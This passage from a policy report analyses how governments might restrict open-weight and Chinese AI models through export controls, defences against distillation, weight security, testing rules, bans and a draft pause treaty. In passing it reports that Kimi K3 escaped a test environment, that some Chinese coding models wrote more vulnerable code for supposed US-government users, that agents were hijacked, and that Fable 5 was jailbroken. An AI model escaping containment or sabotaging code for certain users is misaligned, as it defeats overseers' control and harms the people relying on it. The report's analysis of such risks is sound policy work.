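Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 4.7 million chip-hours to train, as noted earlier, so 760 chips would take about 260 days to train such a model. A laboratory could rent that many chips in each of several unconnected data centres, but if it joined them for one training run, they would count as "linked" and BIS would add them together. The limit is therefore a real obstacle to frontier training but hardly hinders misuse, because 760 chips could run dozens of copies of Kimi K3.

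The rule also burdens companies that have nothing to do with Chinese AI. Companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips, but American-owned companies there don't if their suppliers report the shipments. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore wait for a licence while an American competitor in Brazil gets its chips. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns their lenders that a delay could affect revenue and the value of the collateral. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, so a Chinese online shop can keep renting chips to run its product recommendations.

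Smuggling is the oldest way around the export controls, and its scale is poorly known. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of moving $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

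Newer evidence comes from the Chinese models themselves. The pattern of a model's random starting weights depends partly on the number of processing units in the chip that generated them, and traces of that pattern survive in the finished weights. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the number of units as 132 for Hopper chips and 148 or 152 for Blackwell. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported Blackwell patterns in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. For two of them, including Kimi K3, the researchers reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips. The method identifies the hardware that generated the starting weights, so it is only indirect evidence about the rest of the training. It also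 cannot distinguish a smuggled chip in China from a rented one in Malaysia.

That difference matters legally, because BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered much of this renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised companies that providing computing power as a service was outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress hasn't passed. A data centre challenging the new rule would have a decent argument.

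### Whether chip controls slowed China

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the controls backfired. Over three years of restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed, and Chinese developers built cheaper models and gave them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

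The narrowing gap doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how small the gap would have been without them. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for a good price, so its figures are weak evidence of who leads at the frontier. If several leading Chinese laboratories are training on Blackwell chips, they still depend on American hardware. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. He has a commercial reason to complain, but his complaint suggests that Tencent still needs the chips.

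Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument is stronger about the longer term. In turning away H200s, which are better than the chips Chinese companies make, China's government is accepting slower progress now in return for independence later, and American controls must have strengthened its reasons for doing so. The controls may well have both slowed Chinese laboratories this year and given them a domestic supplier sooner. The Institute for Progress estimates that halving a laboratory's compute would set it back about three months.

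### Blocking distillation

Limits on each customer's use do little against distillation. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February allegations averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a total that a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical timing and thousands of requests for the same kind of reasoning. One network it described ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with requests from ordinary customers.

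Even an accurate detector of fraudulent accounts wrongly flags many honest ones when the honest accounts greatly outnumber the fraudulent. Suppose there are 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and a detector catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,800 accounts correctly and 50,000 wrongly, so if the developer banned them all, more than two thirds of the bans would fall on honest accounts. Researchers are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because someone who tests a model's honesty or its knowledge of chemistry may send it thousands of similar questions, as a distiller would.

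Developers can check who their customers are. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring an official identity document from organisations that wanted some of its most advanced models. This stops casual fraud, but it also shuts out customers who can't or won't provide one, and a determined laboratory can pay other people to register.

Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. OpenAI has shown only summaries of its models' reasoning since it released o1 in 2024, partly to protect its competitive advantage. This also keeps the full reasoning from safety researchers, who use it to look for signs of deception. In 2025, Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed changing a model's choice of words so that a person can still follow its reasoning but a model trained on it learns badly. This somewhat reduces the original model's accuracy.

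It is unclear how well these measures work. Anthropic announced stronger defences in February, but it alleged far larger volumes of distillation for the following summer. Distillation may have grown, or Anthropic may have got better at finding it. Z.ai's reported failure to extract Fable's cyber skills suggests that protecting one dangerous subject is easier than protecting everything a model can do.

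Legal remedies are weak against a company in another country. Copyright helps little, because American law doesn't protect text that no human wrote. Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering but forbids misrepresentation, so the fake accounts would help a developer's case. The developer would still have to show that the answers revealed a secret. A claim for breach of the terms of service is simpler, but a Chinese court would probably have to enforce the judgment. The US government can also restrict what American firms may sell to a company by putting it on the Entity List. It listed Z.ai in January 2025, and Z.ai later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

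If a laboratory trains a model on enough of a developer's text, the developer may at least be able to prove the copying, though only after the new model is in circulation. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a hidden statistical watermark in one model's outputs leaves traces in a model trained on them. They could detect these traces in an open-weight model even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

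### Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model without having to ask it millions of questions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
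|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

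Nevo, Lahav and colleagues thought that SL5 was not yet possible and that a company would need help from national security agencies to reach it. A terrorist group would struggle against SL3, but a major power that badly wanted a model could probably get past SL4. Good security therefore causes the most delay for actors between these two, including criminal syndicates and states with modest hacking services.

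When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security standard should stop most attackers outside governments. The standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically, which puts it at about SL3 or a little below on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses the same scale to recommend security for dangerous capabilities, with SL2 for serious help with biological or cyber attacks and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are targets and don't show what security the company has achieved. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists security controls without placing them on RAND's scale. Security has presumably improved since, but Anthropic delayed its next large training run partly to strengthen its security, so it can't have been satisfied with what it had.

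One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which makes such large files slow to steal. A model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would take about three hours to copy at one gigabit a second. At one megabit a second it would take 130 days, which gives the security staff a good chance of noticing.

This does little against someone who carries a disk out of the building, or who steals the training methods instead of the weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year.

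Stricter security makes ordinary work slower. At the higher levels, engineers use isolated networks, fewer of them can access the weights, and outside researchers can run experiments only under supervision, if at all. Background checks may also affect foreign staff most, as the June directive on Claude did.

### The June 2026 directive

The case began when an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on to officials the concern that attackers could use the jailbreak in cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including those inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam,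 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The company objected that the jailbreak was minor and also affected models that had been on sale for months.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that an export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chip technology to China, but never one this broad. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it restricted foreigners from every country and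 named no military-intelligence use.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the decision on Mythos 5. His letter allowed listed American companies and agencies to use the model, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. By 1 July the Commerce Department had also lifted the restriction on Fable 5, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

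For about two weeks, the directive kept everyone, including hostile states, from using two models through Anthropic's service. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the lasting damage was to trust, because foreign customers had learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. They see Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day as a response, but only the timing and marketing could have been a response, since Z.ai had obviously trained the model long before. They also write that the directive locked out most of the laboratories' own engineers, citing a foreign-born share of up to 70% at the leading laboratories. The share locked out must have been lower, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the directive did not cover.

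### Whether hosted access is an export

Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it requires a "release" of the technology. The dispute over the June directive is mainly about whether letting someone type questions to Claude counts as a release.

The government's best argument is distillation. If a foreign laboratory can rebuild much of a model from its answers, then access to those answers gives away part of the technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a single answer could itself count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. An answer explaining how to build a missile guidance system might qualify. The US government can restrict a service when it has the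 right statute, as the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already do for some cloud services.

Against this, the essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that a Claude user never receives the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It also doesn't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is a similarly laborious way to get at something hidden. Rozenshtein's theory doesn't justify the directive either, since the department restricted the models as a whole without identifying any dangerous answers.

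The arguments against seem stronger for a customer who asks a few hundred questions than for a laboratory that collects 151 million answers, the number Anthropic alleges Alibaba collected. But a rule aimed at such laboratories would not need to cover every foreigner. Because the department lifted the restrictions within weeks, a court could dismiss a lawsuit over them as moot without deciding what counts as an export.

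BIS's November rule leaves the question open. It brings one kind of remote access under export law by treating a data centre's decision to start serving large Chinese customers as a transfer of the chips. But an American company once shipped those chips abroad, whereas Claude's weights may never leave the United States. The rule also removed the only export classification written for model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

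### Why published weights are exempt

That classification, 4E091, was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to any country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the classification covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and excluded all published weights.

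The exclusion follows a general principle of American export law, which mostly leaves published information and software alone. The practical reason is that nobody can license the export of a file already on computers in a hundred countries, and the constitutional reason is that the First Amendment protects publication. In the 1990s the government tried to stop the mathematician Daniel Bernstein from publishing an encryption program, and a federal appeals court held in 1999 that source code could be protected speech. It is less clear that a court would extend this protection to weights, which no person can read.

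Under 4E091, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one carefully guarded data centre abroad, but it would have needed none to publish the same weights on the internet, where a hostile state's hackers could download them. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by choosing the more dangerous option.

Congress or BIS could try to remove the paradox by requiring developers to get a licence before they first publish a model's weights. Encryption offers a partial precedent, because for years programmers had to notify the government when they published certain encryption code. But notification is a much lighter burden than a licence, and a licence to publish would almost certainly be challenged in court. An American licensing rule also wouldn't stop developers from publishing weights in China.

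### Once a comparable foreign model is free to download

If a control would keep a capability from a hostile state for two years, but an open-weight model with the same capability appears after six months, the control delays the state by only six months. With open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, even perfect security for a closed model's weights would keep most of its capabilities from others for less than a year.

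| Control | Effect on someone who wants to use a model of that level | Effect on someone who wants to build a better one |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Limit large-scale use, but not a single attacker | Still a major obstacle |
| Defences against distillation | None | Useful for closed models stronger than the open one |
| Security of weights | None | Useful for stronger models and for training methods |
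| Limits on foreigners' access to hosted models | Almost none, though legitimate customers lose a service | Useful only if they stop distillation of stronger models |

After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, a ban on foreigners using Mythos Preview would have done little to prevent attacks that use such exploits. Protecting the newest closed models would still have mattered, and it would matter even more during a coordinated pause, because an outsider who stole the paused frontier model would catch up immediately.

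Chip controls can lengthen the lag between restricted models and their open equivalents by delaying or weakening the next open model. Defences against distillation may do the same, if the Chinese laboratories owe as much to distillation as Anthropic believes. Both measures are worth keeping even after an open equivalent of a restricted model is available, whereas the restriction on that model is worth keeping only until then.

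BIS had anticipated part of this in 4E091, which dropped its control over any closed model weaker than the most powerful published one. But it measured power by training compute, and efficient developers can match a model with much less compute. By the earlier estimate, Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventeenth of the threshold. A closed model could therefore have stayed under control long after an open model matched its capabilities. A future rule would do better to compare capabilities directly.

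## Rules at and after release on testing, hosting and protection against misuse

Export law mostly does not restrict published weights, but a government can require a developer to test a model before publishing it. It can also set rules for the companies that store and run the copies, and make attacks harder whichever model an attacker uses. In late 2026 the European Union had binding rules for open releases, the United States had a voluntary programme that reportedly excluded them, and China was drafting licences for exports of its strongest models.

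### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. The company has to write technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, it is exempt from the first two requirements. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it makes large users negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro does this, so the company probably has to provide the full documentation.

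The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add smaller models to the category. Anyone who publishes a systemic-risk model has the same duties as the developer of a closed one, including adversarial testing, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 6 × 10²⁴ operations, is below the threshold. The Chinese models with the most training compute are above it, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

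Developers of models with systemic risk also have to protect them against theft. The EU's 2025 code of practice waives its security measures for any model less capable than one that people can already download. Because the code compares models by capability, it avoids the main flaw of the abandoned American rule on weights, which compared them by training compute.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw or recall a model, but that can't remove copies of published weights that people have already downloaded. The Act therefore protects people from an open model mainly through what the developer does before publishing it. A Chinese laboratory with few European customers may not fear the fine much.

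### Voluntary review in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the order was meant only for models with a clear jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause in the order that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing models.

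White House officials explained the testing framework to AI companies on 4 August. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the tests would not apply to Chinese open-weight models, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which also relies on unnamed people who spoke to American media, reports that the framework excluded American open-weight models too. It covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, though officials might review an open model after a breakthrough.

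Xinhua adds that the White House did not intend to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check these accounts against an official text. The nearest public statement came from Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

The exemption matters less than it seems to, because the government can download a published model and test it without anyone's permission. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards let it help build exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. But the exemption gives up testing before publication, when a bad result could still change the developer's decision to publish.

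Testing also does less good if nobody sees the results. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (Khanna, 2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on how Chinese models spread Communist Party messages. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the review should cover open models because Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

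### Bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would replace some voluntary safeguards with legal duties. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it followed the plan. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to require an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer therefore could not rely only on the tests it did for its hosted version.

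The bill would not cover the open models that worry Washington most. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, five times as many as the largest Chinese models have used. The official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill would presumably not cover GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Mythos Preview at building exploits.

The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

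Other bills from that July deal with open models less directly. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would set up tests before deployment and a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. Developers can't shut off downloaded copies, so unless the House bill makes an exception for them, it could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the models it covers.

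### China's draft controls

Chinese leaders promote open models while preparing to restrict the strongest. On 17 July Xi Jinping urged countries to seize a "historic opportunity" in open-source AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the emerging policy as free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models, and a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive.

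Draft Chinese export rules from 16 October would prohibit the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a frontier model, which the draft defines as one with at least 2 trillion parameters, at least 10²⁶ training operations or a place in the top ten of a leaderboard. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry justified the controls partly by the risk that non-state actors would use AI to attack critical infrastructure. American officials have a similar worry.

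The draft might change little in practice. It doesn't cover anything already public, and the ministry promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which presumably has more than 2 trillion parameters, on 4 November. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public material gives companies a reason to release models before the rules are final.

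In its October article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS (2026)) still saw a potential shift away from open weights and considered how it would affect other countries' control over their own AI. A government that relies on Chinese weights could keep the models it has but might not get their successors. If Beijing did stop open releases, that would probably delay dangerous open models more than any American testing law would, since Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open models.

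### What repositories, hosts and compute providers can see

A repository such as Hugging Face can track who uploads a model, how they describe it and how often people download it. It can delete the file or make people apply for access, but it can't monitor what they do with the model after downloading it. It can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but a little further training changes the fingerprint.

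Requiring hosting sites to remove dangerous models would make the models harder to find but would not eliminate them. Civitai, a site for image models, removed models that generate images of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. The EU already requires hosting sites to act when someone reports illegal content, but a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests is usually legal. Banning all such models would also ban those that security researchers use for legitimate work.

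If they keep records, companies that host open models can read customers' requests and the model's answers, block some of them and ban accounts. Lawmakers could require hosts to provide the same safeguards as the developer of a closed model. The FRONTIER Act's planning and audit duties apply to developers, so a company that only runs somebody else's model would not be covered. Competition discourages voluntary monitoring. The Manhattan Institute notes that any company with servers can offer an open model, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A host that pays for monitoring has to charge more or earn less, and customers who want to misuse the model can switch to a host that doesn't monitor them.

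Providers of large amounts of computing power know who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, but usually not what the chips are doing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreigners' large training runs, but it hadn't finished the rule when the Biden administration ended. Such requirements work best for large customers, because a criminal gang could run Kimi K3 on about eight chips, and a threshold low enough to catch the gang would also catch many ordinary businesses.

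None of the three kinds of company is involved once someone has the file and a suitable machine. The Atlantic Council reports that more than 30 new laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory can run models of about 120 billion parameters. Kimi K3 would need the memory of eleven of them, so a laptop owner has to use a weaker model. Even legal use of this kind is hard to count. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, points out that it doesn't appear in the billing records of services like OpenRouter. The police can seize a laptop, but only after something else has made them suspicious.

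### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

Most people who wanted to build a virus would have to buy DNA. DNA synthesis companies can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who say they have about 80% of the world's capacity, do this voluntarily. But when Edison, Toner and Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's knowledge, 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the researchers knew how to disguise them, so their 2024 result is stronger evidence of gaps in the screening than of what a novice could do.

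Screening can be improved quickly once somebody finds a weakness. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software might not recognize their genetic sequences. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. If someone placed 20 orders and each had an independent 3% chance of getting through, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did. Companies would stop many more such attempts if they warned one another after the first suspicious order. The law also has gaps. A 2024 American framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not cover private buyers, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise it.

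Installing a software patch now takes far longer than writing one. At the final of an American government competition in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, of the flaws attackers were known to exploit, 85% were still unrepaired 30 days after a patch came out, 47% after 60 days and 8% after a year. Attackers typically began scanning for such flaws within five days. These figures predate the models of 2026, which can turn a published fix into an attack within a day or two, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

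The June order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a draft House bill would make AI companies give maintainers of open-source software access to models that find and fix flaws. It also reports that AI-written bug reports have overwhelmed many maintainers. Both measures should produce more patches, but hospitals and water companies would still need staff to install them.

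Disease surveillance limits the harm from both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Health agencies often aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more day and start an effective response within another seven. In a 2023 study of 41 health emergencies in five countries, Bochner and colleagues found that authorities detected 54% in time but met all three targets in only 27%. If infections double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many cases. Vaccines take much longer. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. An international effort to cut that to 100 days has not yet been tested in a new pandemic.

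### Banning Chinese models

The narrowest ban would cover the government itself. An order made public in October keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee recommended barring all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

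The best argument for this ban concerns sabotage and spying rather than terrorism. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's finding that attackers were on average 12 times more likely to hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models than agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. It also cites a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in these models. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so the weakness doesn't come from open weights as such. For a defence contractor, avoiding the risk is probably worth paying for another model.

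A general ban is harder to justify and to write. In July the White House was reportedly considering adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes this as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. But the list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, not what they may download from it, and Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 while Z.ai was on the list. A ban would need a rule against hosting or using the models. If the president relied on emergency economic powers to impose it, he would also face a law that protects imports of information. Judges cited that law in 2020 when they blocked his first attempt to ban TikTok.

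A US import ban on Chinese models would mostly stop people who obey it, such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash, which uses several Chinese model families. Terrorist groups in other countries and foreign intelligence services could still download the same files. A lone attacker in the United States would lose the convenience of American hosts and repositories, which might deter the least determined. Anthropic adds that the most dangerous Chinese model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the army, which an import ban wouldn't affect.

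Uren reports that 60% of Americans' requests through OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, but if Chinese models were banned, most companies would pay less than that by switching to a cheaper American model. Companies that have adapted a Chinese model, as Cursor did for Composer 2, would also have to repeat that expensive work. Some companies may stop using Chinese models without a ban. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk.

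The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and then cost billions of dollars to remove (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The comparison is fair for deeply customised products, but a company that only sends requests to a hosted model can often switch by changing a few lines of code, whereas telephone companies had to replace equipment on thousands of towers. Lawmakers would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. Hugging Face lists more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own version of Qwen in June, according to Lawfare.

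Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes letting any model into the American market if it passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The rule would apply equally to American developers and would give Moonshot a reason to test its models. But a laboratory that cared little about American customers could ignore the rule, and everyone else could still download the weights.

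### Encouraging American models

The House committees found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. They recommend a national initiative that would give developers public computing power and shared evaluation facilities. It would also give them lawful access to American frontier models for training, something Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of taking without permission.

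The Manhattan Institute's October proposal offers laboratories antitrust protection in return for scheduled and independently tested open releases. It is meant to help businesses plan around American open models, which laboratories now release irregularly. American models also have less permissive licences. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 29% of American models have one of two common permissive licences, compared with 81% of Chinese ones. Congress could attach the release condition to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, a Senate bill on antitrust law and the sharing of AI risks introduced in July.

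The releases would have to be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute thinks such models exist but admits that the range is narrow. It may be even narrower for programming, because an American model good enough to replace GLM-5.3 would probably have similar hacking skills. The proposal depends on which test evaluators use. They would find little added risk if they compared the model with GLM-5.3, but they might reject it if they asked whether it could help attackers at all.

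Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them. That argument is weaker for the first open model with a new dangerous skill, because its release would give attackers that skill sooner, whatever the developer's nationality.

### The options compared

| Option | Actors delayed | Beneficial uses lost | What remains if another country's laboratory releases anyway |
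|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before an open release | Opportunists and small groups, if a bad result postpones the release | Early access for researchers and small companies | Knowledge of what such a model can do, and some time to prepare |
| Voluntary review of closed models only | Few, since open models escape it | Almost none | Early repair of flaws that the closed models found |
| Removal duties for repositories | People who need a ready-made model without refusals | Some security and safety research | The foreign model is harder to find, but copies survive elsewhere |
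| Monitoring by hosts | People without their own hardware, until they find a lax host | Confidential use, and legitimate work that filters block | Most of the benefit on domestic hosts, whatever the model's origin |
| Identity checks by compute providers | Hostile states and foreign laboratories that rent many chips | Privacy, and quick access for foreign start-ups | Limits on large-scale use and further training, but not on a single attacker |
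| Ban on Chinese models in government and sensitive infrastructure | Spies and saboteurs who would exploit flaws in those models | Cheap models for agencies and contractors | Full protection of those systems from the models' own flaws, none from attackers who use the models |
| General ban on Chinese open models | Mainly businesses that obey the law, and perhaps a few casual attackers | Cheap, adaptable models for companies, researchers and defenders | Attackers elsewhere have the model, and American defenders may not |
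| Scheduled, tested American releases | None, and some attackers may gain access sooner | None directly | A domestic alternative for businesses |
| DNA screening, faster patching and disease surveillance | Attackers who need to buy DNA or rely on known flaws; states with their own laboratories least | Some delay and expense for laboratories and software users | Nearly all of the protection |

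## Writing weight release into a pause agreement

Most national controls lose much of their effect once a laboratory in another country publishes a comparable model. A pause agreement could bind several countries, but its drafters would have to decide how to handle the release of weights.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, published the full text of a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody can do it safely, which they think may take decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

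### Which training stops

The draft would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Of the remaining runs, only those above 10²² would need permission in advance. The developer would have to hand over its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

These limits are low. By the earlier estimate, training Kimi K2.5 took about six times as many operations as the limit on new training allows, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold is a hundred times that limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because the same compute produces better models every year.

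The limit on further training matters most for open weights. It covers any training of a model that existed before the agreement, so it would apply to the kind of work that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. Cursor's training of Composer 2 used an estimated 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 180 times the limit. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 was much closer to the limit. Its $294,000 cost, at $2 a chip-hour, corresponds to 147,000 chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10²³ operations at the speed of V3's initial training. That would be 1.8 times the limit, but reinforcement learning usually keeps chips less busy, so the real figure may have been below it.

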